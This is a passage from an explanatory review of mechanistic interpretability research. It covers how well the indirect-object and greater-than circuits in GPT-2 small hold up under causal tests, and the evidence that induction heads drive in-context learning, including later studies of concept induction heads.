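Results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13. With 100 samples, the standard error of each average is about 0.21, so both results are clearly above zero and below the faithfulness score. Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. First, causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from another sentence, which does more damage than the averages used in the faithfulness test. Second, the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads, so a name mover still benefits from routes that the circuit diagram doesn't include, while causal scrubbing cuts those routes. Variengien's view of the explanation worsened,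 but not enough to "strongly question the claims from the paper". Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter.

The low total score doesn't undo the results for individual parts, where each prediction could have failed. Three heads copy names, four others steer their attention, and heads at S2 detect that John has occurred before. But these numbers don't support the larger claim that GPT-2 small prefers Mary *because* it runs the three steps through these 26 heads. Under the strictest test, the connections described produce about a fifth of the preference. The rest might come from the same algorithm running through other routes or from something else, and causal scrubbing can't distinguish between these possibilities. The confirmed algorithm is best understood as a partial description of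 the model's main strategy.

The model's mistakes suggest what the circuit is missing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the 26-head circuit with GPT-2 small sentence by sentence. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In most of the sentences where they disagreed, the circuit correctly chose Mary and the model chose John, so the circuit performed the task better than the model.

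They then restored 63 of the omitted pairs of heads and positions. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, the circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14% before the change, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Restoring random pairs of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Some of the restored heads affect how the name "Mary" is represented at its own position, which changes the name movers' keys. In 35 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, changing those keys was enough to produce the wrong name, although Wang and colleagues had set them aside as unlikely to matter much for the task.

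The object in the sentence mattered more often. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the restored heads read from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", which corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. What John is giving can therefore change how strongly the model avoids John's name, although none of the three steps involves the object.

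## Greater-than: what internal tests confirmed and what they added

Wang and colleagues could leave the MLPs running and unanalysed because attention heads do most of the work of choosing between two names. In greater-than, the MLPs do most of the work. Hanna and colleagues started from a heatmap in which probability jumps just after the start year. The obvious candidate algorithm has two steps:

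1. Bring the last two digits of the start year (32, for a war that began in 1732) to END.
2. Raise the probability of two-digit numbers above 32.

Some head had to bring 32, or something computed from it, to END, so the first step was hardly in doubt. It was less clear where the comparison happens, because two possibilities would produce the same heatmap. An MLP at the position of "32" could compute "33 or later" before any head moves the information to END. Alternatively, the heads could move the number itself, and the MLPs at END could do the comparison.

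### Tracing the year

Like Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn, they replaced what it sends directly to the logits at END with what it sends when the war starts in 1701, and recorded how far the probability difference fell. MLPs 8 to 11, in the last four layers, and head 9.1 mattered most.

The next patches showed what feeds those four MLPs. MLP 11 relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, and MLP 10 mostly on 8 and 9. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relies on six heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). Some tests had to cover several routes at once. For example, MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both routes together to test what feeds it.

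The seven heads attend from END to the last two digits of the start year. To see what the heads write at END, Hanna and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which tokens that output favours. For a war that began in 1732, the heads favour "32" over every other token in the vocabulary. They copy only the number itself, so the MLPs at END must make the comparison afterwards.

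On its own, the heads' output would give 1732 as the end year of a war that began in 1732, which this task counts as an error. The model's outputs showed no sign of this stage, because its top answer was a valid year on every prompt.

The heads may simply be doing induction. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also act as induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. In the war prompt, "32" followed the first "17", and "17" has just appeared again, so an induction head would attend to "32" and make it more likely. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes the heads in GPT-2 medium this way. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, part of its greater-than circuit is a general copying mechanism, and the later MLPs turn the copied number into a preference for larger ones.

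Hanna and colleagues also traced the circuit back to the input tokens. At the position of "32", MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 prepare the information that the seven heads use.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers fed the true start year through the circuit's connections and the 1701 prompt through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. When they extended the circuit back to the input tokens, the difference was 71.5%.

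The cutoff sharpness (the jump in probability around the start year) was 6% in the full model, 8% in the circuit and 10.5% in the extended version. Something outside the circuit therefore seems to make the full model's cutoff less sharp. A score that rewards valid years can't show whether the circuit reproduces this softer cutoff.

In the reverse test, the circuit received the 1701 prompt and the rest of the model received the true one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, compared with about −2% for guessing evenly. At −36.6%, valid years had at most about 32% of the probability on average. The MLPs still favoured later years, but later than 1701 rather than the true date.

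That large negative score shows the circuit matters, but its size is hard to interpret. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that disabling the whole model in this way did less damage than disabling the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead of taking them from a contrast prompt. They concluded that a knockout score isn't enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement activations come from another prompt.

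Shi and colleagues also put the circuit through three strict tests, and it failed all of them:

- If the circuit were equivalent to the model, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The split was too uneven.
- If the circuit did all the relevant work, the scores of the model without it should be statistically unrelated to the scores of the intact model. They were still related.
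- If the circuit were minimal, removing any of its connections should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections without making the circuit match the model less well.

The indirect-object circuit failed the same three tests. But both circuits matched the full model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections did, so neither is an arbitrary selection. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit therefore includes important parts of the mechanism, along with many connections that the task hardly needs.

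Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the connections without patching. They calculated how much each component contributed to later ones during ordinary runs of the model. After excluding layer 0, which contributes heavily to everything, they tested four claims from the original study, each naming a group of components that feeds a later one. For every claim, the group's highest-ranked member was among the top four contributors to that later component.

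This is a lenient standard, because one strong member is enough to meet it. Among the six heads said to feed MLP 8, head 5.5 ranked second but head 8.8 ranked 31st. MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9 but only the 27th largest to MLP 11. These results don't refute the weaker connections, since a low contribution doesn't disprove a causal effect, but those connections would be natural ones to retest.

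Automated searches have mostly found sets of heads similar to those in the original study. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), the original heads scored 0.768 when every MLP was left on, and an automatically chosen set scored 0.761. The circuit in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) includes some heads in later layers that the original lacks, but the paper does not establish whether they help with the task.

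Researchers also score circuit searches against the original circuit, but the list of heads they use has changed slightly. The contextual-decomposition paper and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) both list eight heads, the original seven plus 6.1. Hanna and colleagues place head 6.1 in the mechanism for a related task, continuing a list of numbers. A search that correctly left it out of the war circuit would therefore score lower against the eight-head list.

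### Four MLPs with different jobs

The same logit lens showed that the four MLPs don't all do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues then separately patched each MLP's direct connection to the logits and its indirect connections through later MLPs to see which mattered more.

| MLP | What its output favours | Fall in performance, direct connection patched | Fall in performance, indirect connections patched |
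|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The start year itself, with no general preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Not reported | None exist |

MLP 8 works mainly by influencing the others. MLP 10 acts mostly directly, and its direct effect is the most important of the first three. MLP 11 seems to add an upper limit on how long the event can last. Some limit on duration was already visible in the heatmap, but nothing in the outputs suggested that one MLP would favour a limited range while two others favour all later years. The limit in MLP 11 is also much looser than the 15 to 20 years in the model's predictions, so it can't fully explain those predictions.

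*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found much the same arrangement in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Heads attend from the final "17" to the last two digits of the start year, and MLPs 17 to 23 do most of the comparison. Only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belong to the model's indirect-object circuit.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the behaviour during the training of the Pythia models. Models with at least 160 million parameters all learned it at about the same rate. It appeared immediately after induction heads, which in most models formed soon after about 2 billion tokens of training. This order would be expected if greater-than depends on induction heads to fetch the start year, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

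But a model can show the behaviour without this circuit. DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, has only six layers and so has no MLPs 8 to 11. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2 retains 87.7% of greater-than performance but loses the indirect-object circuit entirely. The study starts from a different list of greater-than heads than the original analysis did, so this figure is weak evidence about which parts of the mechanism survived. It still suggests that a much shallower model can produce most of the same behaviour.

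### Why one neuron can't compare two numbers

Hanna and colleagues looked inside MLP 10 because it contributes most directly to the answer. An MLP consists of many neurons, 3,072 of them in this case. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and writes a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Ignoring the final rescaling, what neuron $j$ adds to the logit of end year $y$ when the start year is $s$ is

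$$c_j(s, y) = a_j(s)\, w_j(y)$$

Here $a_j(s)$ is the activation and $w_j(y)$ is the fixed amount by which the neuron favours or disfavours $y$. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "60" and subtracts 1 from that of "20". Doubling its activation changes these to +4 and −2 but can't move the boundary between favoured and disfavoured years. A comparison requires that boundary to move as the start year changes.

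Neurons can move the boundary between valid and invalid end years when their outputs are summed. Suppose a table has a row for each of the 97 start years and a column for each end year, with 1 where the end year is later and 0 elsewhere. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so reproducing the table exactly would take at least 97 neurons. But the model only has to give valid years clearly higher logits than invalid ones, which doesn't require an exact copy.

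When the researchers patched the neurons one by one, most had almost no effect. The important ones each contributed to part of the task, in different ways. The fourth most important neuron always favours later years, whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers every end year when the start year is in the last ten or so, where few valid answers remain.

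Added together, the top ten neurons roughly favour years after the start year. The top 100 or 200 show a sharper pattern, with a consistent rise from the start year to the year after it. Hanna and colleagues got the same patterns when they patched the neurons and measured the change in the logits, so the result doesn't depend on the logit lens, which ignores the final rescaling.

Neurons may not be the simplest units for describing this calculation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with a *transcoder*, a wider network trained to imitate an MLP with only a few of its features active at a time. Their method again identified MLP 10 and the route through head 9.1. They kept only the features or neurons whose activations varied most across 100 start years, and set the others to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 units,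 features gave a higher probability difference than neurons.

Adding the 24th feature, which raised all the years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Without that feature, the transcoder still scored below the original model, but a handful of features recovered most of the original score. The three features that varied most each respond to a range of start years and favour the years that follow. This suggests a concrete version of step 2, in which a few features with overlapping ranges cover the century and their effects add up to an approximate comparison.

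The units also seem to have uses beyond sentences about wars. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) split GPT-2 small's MLPs into different units, ranked them by their importance for greater-than and checked what activates them in ordinary Wikipedia text. Two of the top three units in layer 10 respond to numbers and years, such as the date in "published in 1758". The top units in layer 6 respond to units of measurement, punctuation and a mixture of words. A language model wrote these labels from the examples that activated the units most strongly, so the labels are rough.

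### An ordered map that the model barely needs

GPT-2 small has something that looks like a number line for years. Hanna and colleagues took the residual stream that enters MLP 8 for each of the 97 start years and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Plotted along the first two directions, the years lie in order, increasing clockwise. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, has the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, does not.

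The model's embeddings for two-digit numbers are already arranged by size, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads only have to bring the two groups together and move the information to END.

This lead was promising because an earlier study had found that a small transformer trained on modular addition developed orderly number representations only when it stopped memorising and began to generalise. But causal tests gave it little support. Removing the directions found by the analysis hardly changed GPT-2 small's performance. The researchers then removed the start year from the heads' output using LEACE, which erases whatever information a linear readout could recover. This lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%, about four-fifths of its original value.

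If the MLPs relied only on the year's place along a line, both interventions should have done far more damage. Information about the year matters, because performance collapsed when the heads carried 01 instead of the real year. Enough of that information must therefore have reached the MLPs in some other form after the erasure. MLPs are nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear readout can't recover. They might also identify "32" as a particular token without using its place in the order.

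The results don't rule out an internal number line. The 17-point fall suggests that linear information about the year contributes to the model's performance, and a curved or scattered representation could still encode order. But the neat plot alone is weak evidence that the model compares numbers by their positions on it. Hanna and colleagues similarly conclude that the orderly representation may not fully explain the ability.

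### Back to prompts

If the circuit implements a general comparison, it should also work on sentences that aren't about how long something lasted. Hanna and colleagues tried a range of prompts and, where the model favoured later numbers, tested how much of the model's performance the original circuit could reproduce alone. In the prompts, YY stands for two digits that vary.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Share of performance the circuit recovers |
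|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from \$ 17YY to \$ 17 | Higher prices, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Higher numbers, correctly | 67.8%, or 90.3% with extra components |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
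| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Numbers on both sides of YY | Other components at work |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | Often 04 instead of 05 | Other components at work |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY again | Other components at work |

On the first three prompts, the probability difference was at least 69%. For the rising list, the model also uses MLP 7 and two more heads, 6.1 and 7.11, and adding these raised the recovery to 90.3%. The recovery for prices is also above 90% in an appendix, slightly higher than in the main text.

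The two wrong predictions in the middle of the table are the most informative. An event that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, and years BC count down, so the correct completions are smaller numbers. GPT-2 small uses the same circuit on both prompts and predicts larger numbers. When Hanna and colleagues patched parts of the circuit with 01 inputs, performance on these prompts improved, because the circuit was causing the errors.

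These errors are much better evidence about the mechanism than more correct answers would have been. A model that used the meaning of the sentences and a model that matched a familiar frame would both do well on ordinary war prompts, but only the second would be expected to keep favouring later years when the sentence is reversed. The internal test also shows that the errors don't come from a separate faulty mechanism.

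On the last three prompts, the model relied on a different set of heads and MLPs. For "17YY is smaller than 17", it gave the answer that simple copying would give, since YY followed the earlier "17". The greater-than circuit would have produced a correct answer here, but the model didn't use it. So besides using the circuit in some places where it shouldn't, GPT-2 small fails to use it in at least one place where it would work.

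The researchers also tested GPT-2 small on lists of random four-digit numbers from the same century, such as "1743, 1718, 1765, 17", where nothing in the prompt implies that the next number should be larger or smaller. With short lists, the model mostly continued with a number larger than the last. As the lists grew longer, the share of smaller continuations rose smoothly, reaching one half at 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit was again responsible for this behaviour.

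The model therefore seems to favour larger numbers almost by default, and this preference weakens only after plenty of evidence that a list has no order. That would explain the results on the reversed and BC prompts without supposing that the model treats them as greater-than problems. The default can't be unconditional, though, because the falling list and the "smaller than" prompt, both quite short, don't trigger it.

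### Lookup or comparison

MLPs 8 to 11 might compare numbers by a general method or store which end years go with each start year. Hanna and colleagues say their evidence can't settle this and suggest that the mechanism is "something in between". They cite the weak causal evidence for the ordered representation and the model's failures on related operations such as "less than" as evidence against a general method. They also argue that the model does more than simply memorise, because it can recognise many situations that call for a larger number, find the relevant number and then activate a dedicated mechanism, even if that mechanism only retrieves stored facts.

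Some of this evidence is less decisive than it looks. The circuit's success with prices shows that the model doesn't have a separate table for wars, but a single table for two-digit tokens would also explain it, because a price of 1732 dollars ends in the same token, "32", as the year 1732. The failures on reversed sentences are also weak evidence against a comparison, since a model that compared numbers perfectly but at the wrong time would make the same errors. These failures show that the model is bad at deciding when to prefer larger numbers, but they don't show how it identifies them.

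If the circuit is also active on random lists, where nothing calls for a larger number, its activity on war and price prompts is weaker evidence that the model recognises a greater-than situation.

The transcoder results make the middle position more specific. A feature that responds to a range of start years and favours later years is a kind of stored association, but one that covers many years at once and reflects their order. A few such features would give an approximate comparison with a gradual cutoff, which more specialised units could sharpen. This is coarser than a table with a separate row for every year and less general than a rule for comparing any two numbers. The account is tentative, since Dunefsky and colleagues say only that this may approximately happen, and it covers only one of the four MLPs.

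Prompts with numbers written as words would be a better test of generality, because a table of two-digit tokens would be useless for them. Hanna and colleagues published no such prompts, but there is related evidence from another model. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They calculated what the main successor head in Pythia-1.4B would output for each item, using the model's weights and no surrounding sentence. The head favoured the next item, and it also favoured items further ahead over earlier ones. The pattern is clear for "first" to "tenth", so it isn't limited to digits.

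On ordinary text, this head also sometimes helped the model predict a later item that wasn't the next one, such as "third" after "first". An attention head in that model can therefore contribute a preference for larger values itself, whereas the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit mainly pass on the start year. Gould and colleagues found that features encoding a number's last digit explain much of how the head finds the next number. Those features don't produce the preference for larger values, so it must come from other information about the number, which the researchers didn't identify.

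## Induction: what internal tests confirmed and what they added

The induction rule was never much in doubt, because it just describes the behaviour: after "A B … A", raise the probability of B. The outputs did not show how a transformer could follow this rule. Elhage and colleagues worked out an answer from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues used that answer to predict when the behaviour should appear in training and in which models. They also made the much bolder proposal that induction heads might account for most of what language models gain from context.

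### A mark left by the token before

If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr D", the next token should be "urs", because the name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". No head in a one-layer model can find "urs" by the induction rule. In such a model, a head's attention to a position depends on the current token and the token at that position, and nothing about "urs" itself shows that it followed "D" earlier.

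Two heads in successive layers can find it:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends one place back from every position and writes down which token is there. The first "urs" now carries a mark meaning "came after D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. The query matches keys that contain the mark "came after D", so the head attends to the first "urs".
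3. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "urs".

Once "urs" is in the text, the same steps lead to "ley". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the special token at the start of the text and contributes nothing.

Leaving out other influences, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

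Here $t_i$ is a vector that identifies the token at position $i$. The matrix $W$, a product of weights from both heads, scores how well any two tokens match. The induction rule requires $W$ to favour pairs of identical tokens. The token at position $j$, "urs", doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect whether the head attends to that position, but it does determine what the head copies.

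Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test this account's prediction about the weights. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

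The check could have failed even though the researchers had chosen these heads by the strength of their link to the previous-token head. A strong link can have either sign, and the researchers had no reason to expect positive eigenvalues unless the account was right. The bug later found in their link scores weakens this argument only a little. The faulty scores favoured heads whose queries used the information that the previous-token head had written, but like the correct scores, they measured size and not sign.

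In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported tests of the mechanism in other two-layer models. Redwood replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one place back avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token, avoided about 65%. Letting it also match the last two tokens together, as in "A B C … A B", avoided another 10%. The textbook rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's attention but only about two thirds of the induction head's.

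### Heads that form in the same window

If induction heads cause the abrupt rise in the in-context learning score, they should form when the score rises. Olsson and colleagues tracked both through the training of 34 models, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They scored the heads by measuring prefix matching on repeated strings of random tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window of training as the rise in every model with more than one layer, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the abrupt rise.

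The window also appears as a small bump in the overall loss, the only place where the training curve isn't convex. One-layer models don't have this bump. Learning most abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, would change the curve too little to see, because it averages over so many tokens.

The timing is much better established in small models than in large ones. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, with the number of training steps doubling from one snapshot to the next. For most of the large models, one snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. The rise happens between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion, so only one snapshot falls within it. Two changes could happen far apart between snapshots and still look simultaneous.

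A shared cause is also possible, as Olsson and colleagues note. The window might be when a model first learns to use the output of one layer in another, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form. They also looked for an outside trigger and found no scheduled change in the training settings that matched the window. For the small models, though, the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the window began at about 1 billion. Small models trained on a different dataset, made up only of books, showed the same pattern.

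A later theoretical study examined how such a head could form abruptly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave a simplified two-layer transformer a list of items with labels and then asked for the label of one of the items. They proved that, under certain idealised conditions, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these 19 numbers became large:

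- One makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head would.
- One makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching mark.
- One copies that label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers and fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, and that the time until the whole head forms grows with the square of the context length. For long contexts, doubling the length makes this time about four times as long.

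This shows that an induction head can form without other mechanisms, and that its formation alone can cause a sudden drop in loss. But it can't rule out the shared cause in real models, because the toy task gives the model nothing else to learn.

### Giving one layer the missing information

One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so their lack of in-context learning is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to supply exactly what the induction mechanism says is missing. The head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally takes an earlier layer. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

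$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own number $\alpha$, learned in training, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is close to 0, the key at "urs" is almost entirely the key of "D". A single head can then match the current "D" to that key and copy "urs", without using another layer.

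If the mechanism is right, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the abrupt rise in in-context learning, and they did. Two-layer models can form induction heads with ordinary keys, but the rise came earlier in those with smeared keys than in otherwise identical models without them.

This prediction was demanding because a general benefit of depth wouldn't have appeared in a one-layer model. The two-layer result could also have counted against the hypothesis, because if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time. But smeared keys make any attention pattern that depends on the preceding token easier to learn, so the experiment supports a family of mechanisms of which induction is the simplest. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in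 in-context learning, and that larger models may well use others.

### Removing the heads

The most direct test was to remove heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 knockouts. They removed one head at a time at many points in training and measured the losses on 10,000 passages. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt rise to the end of training.

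Some attention heads were certain to matter, since only attention heads move information between positions. The test could have shown that in-context learning depended mainly on heads other than induction heads. Instead, removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, because a damaged model is worse at predicting tokens from general knowledge, so context can improve its predictions more.

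In their main results, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept the attention patterns of all later heads unchanged. This hides most of what a previous-token head does. The head controls where the induction head attends, so with that attention frozen, the induction head still copies from the right place even when the previous-token head is removed. The knockouts therefore measure how much the induction heads' copying matters, while the evidence that induction heads depend on an earlier head comes from the weights and from Redwood's experiments.

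In small models with MLPs, the knockouts clearly show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for most of it. An MLP may combine information from several heads, so the effect of removing one head no longer measures its share. In the six-layer model with MLPs, however, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score. In the six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect much like undoing the abrupt change, and Olsson and colleagues don't know what that head does.

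They had no knockouts for the large models, because the cost was too high. Their own assessment of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

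The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests partly on evidence that these models behave like small ones. They show the same rise in the in-context learning score and form the same kind of heads, with no visible sign that a different mechanism takes over. But a large model has many more heads, and some might combine across layers in ways that aren't possible in a small model. If such heads form in the same period of training, they could account for most of the in-context learning without changing any of these measurements.

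### A mistake the mechanism predicts

The mechanism also explains the new error at the first "Mrs Potter" in the *Harry Potter* passage. The key at the "D" of each earlier "Mrs Dursley" encodes that the previous token was "Mrs", so at the "Mrs" of "Mrs Potter" an induction head should attend to those D's and make "D" more likely instead of "Potter". Olsson and colleagues plotted the loss on "Potter" throughout training and found that it rose while induction heads were forming.

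For a broader test, Olsson and colleagues compared the effects of training with the effects of knockouts. They took one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded how the loss on each changed over the window. This gives a list of 10,000 numbers, which they scaled to length one and treated as a direction $v$. For each head $h$, they made a second list, $d_h$, of how the losses changed when they removed that head, and calculated

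$$v \cdot d_h = \sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000} v_n\, d_{h,n}$$

The result is negative if removing the head tends to reverse what happened during the window, and it was negative for induction heads in the small models. This connects the heads to the whole pattern of gains and losses across many texts, whereas the in-context learning score connects them only to an average.

### What the copying had not suggested

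Neither a model's outputs nor a map of the induction head's attention shows that copying depends on a head in an earlier layer. The map would show the second "D" attending to "urs", and a reader might conclude that the head had recognised something about "urs". Elhage and colleagues add that measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in the inputs, a standard way of finding which inputs matter, could also miss the connection. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change to the key there makes almost no difference.

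Olsson and colleagues briefly report evidence that GPT-2 can also do this copying through a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose the first "D" is at position 2, "urs" is at position 3, and "D" occurs again at position 51. An earlier head attends from position 51 back to the first "D" and copies its position, 2. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 3. Here the earlier head changes the induction head's query, whereas previous-token heads change its keys.

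GPT-2 can do this because it adds position information to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. Anthropic's models use position only to compute queries and keys, so their heads have no stored position to copy. The random-token test can't distinguish the two mechanisms because both produce the same attention and the same prediction. Wang and colleagues found that previous-token heads feed the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads, so the model also seems to have the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described.

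In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend to the right position but lower the logit of the token there. These heads meet only half of the definition of an induction head. Like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, they counteract the behaviour seen in the outputs, so correct copying does not reveal them.

### Heads that copy more than tokens

Olsson and colleagues describe three induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, two of which do more than copy. The first only repeats earlier text. The second helps to translate. When a sentence appears in English, then French, then German, the head attends at each word to the word that should come next in the earlier versions, even where the word order differs. The third picks out categories. In a list with four categories, where lines such as "June grape" are labelled 1 and lines such as "blue pear" are labelled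 3, it attends mostly to earlier lines that combine the same kinds of word. At the colon before each label, about 65% of its attention goes to lines in the right category.

All three heads also attend to the right places in strings of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads follow a looser form of the induction rule, in which the earlier A and B only have to resemble the new ones. If earlier layers represent English "temple" and German "Tempel" similarly, a head that matches similar representations would translate. It would still copy random tokens exactly, because a token resembles itself more than anything else.

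The evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Olsson and colleagues chose the heads because they were interesting, and present them only as evidence that the broader hypothesis is plausible. The translation head also barely satisfies the copying half of the definition, scoring 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for the head that repeats text. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

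Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for such heads systematically in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted heads that carry a whole word at once, so they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test worked as follows:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". Repeat the random tokens and add "w".
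2. Make a contrast prompt by replacing everything in the first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output at the last repeated random token, just before "w", and put it into the contrast prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the "w".

A head that copies one token at a time would only help with "w" at that point. If a head's output also helps with "ax", the head has probably carried information about the whole word. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the words with random tokens, this effect was at most a third as large at its peak, so the heads weren't simply copying two tokens together.

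They call the heads that score highest *concept induction heads*. These tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning, while ordinary *token induction heads* attend to the very next token. There was little overlap between the two groups. Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group in Llama-2-7b and gave the model lists of words to repeat or transform:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
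|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Repeat English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Much worse |

Ordinary copying hadn't suggested two mechanisms because either route can repeat English words, and the output looks the same whichever one the model uses (middle row). The test that defines an induction head uses random tokens, which have no meaning to copy, so it detects only the token route.

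With 32 of the token induction heads disabled, the models began to paraphrase text they were asked to repeat. Llama-2-7b reordered a sentence about rereading "my comments to his lines" and replaced "to" with "on", but kept the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line expression. Like "Mrs Potter", these errors show what the remaining mechanism was copying.

A patching experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meanings. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token heads separated the tasks less clearly.

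Olsson and colleagues found single heads that did both literal and abstract matching, while Feucht and colleagues found mostly separate heads for each. But some heads in Llama-2-7b scored fairly well on both kinds of attention. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, which suggests that token-copying heads can develop into concept heads.

### When a token has had several successors

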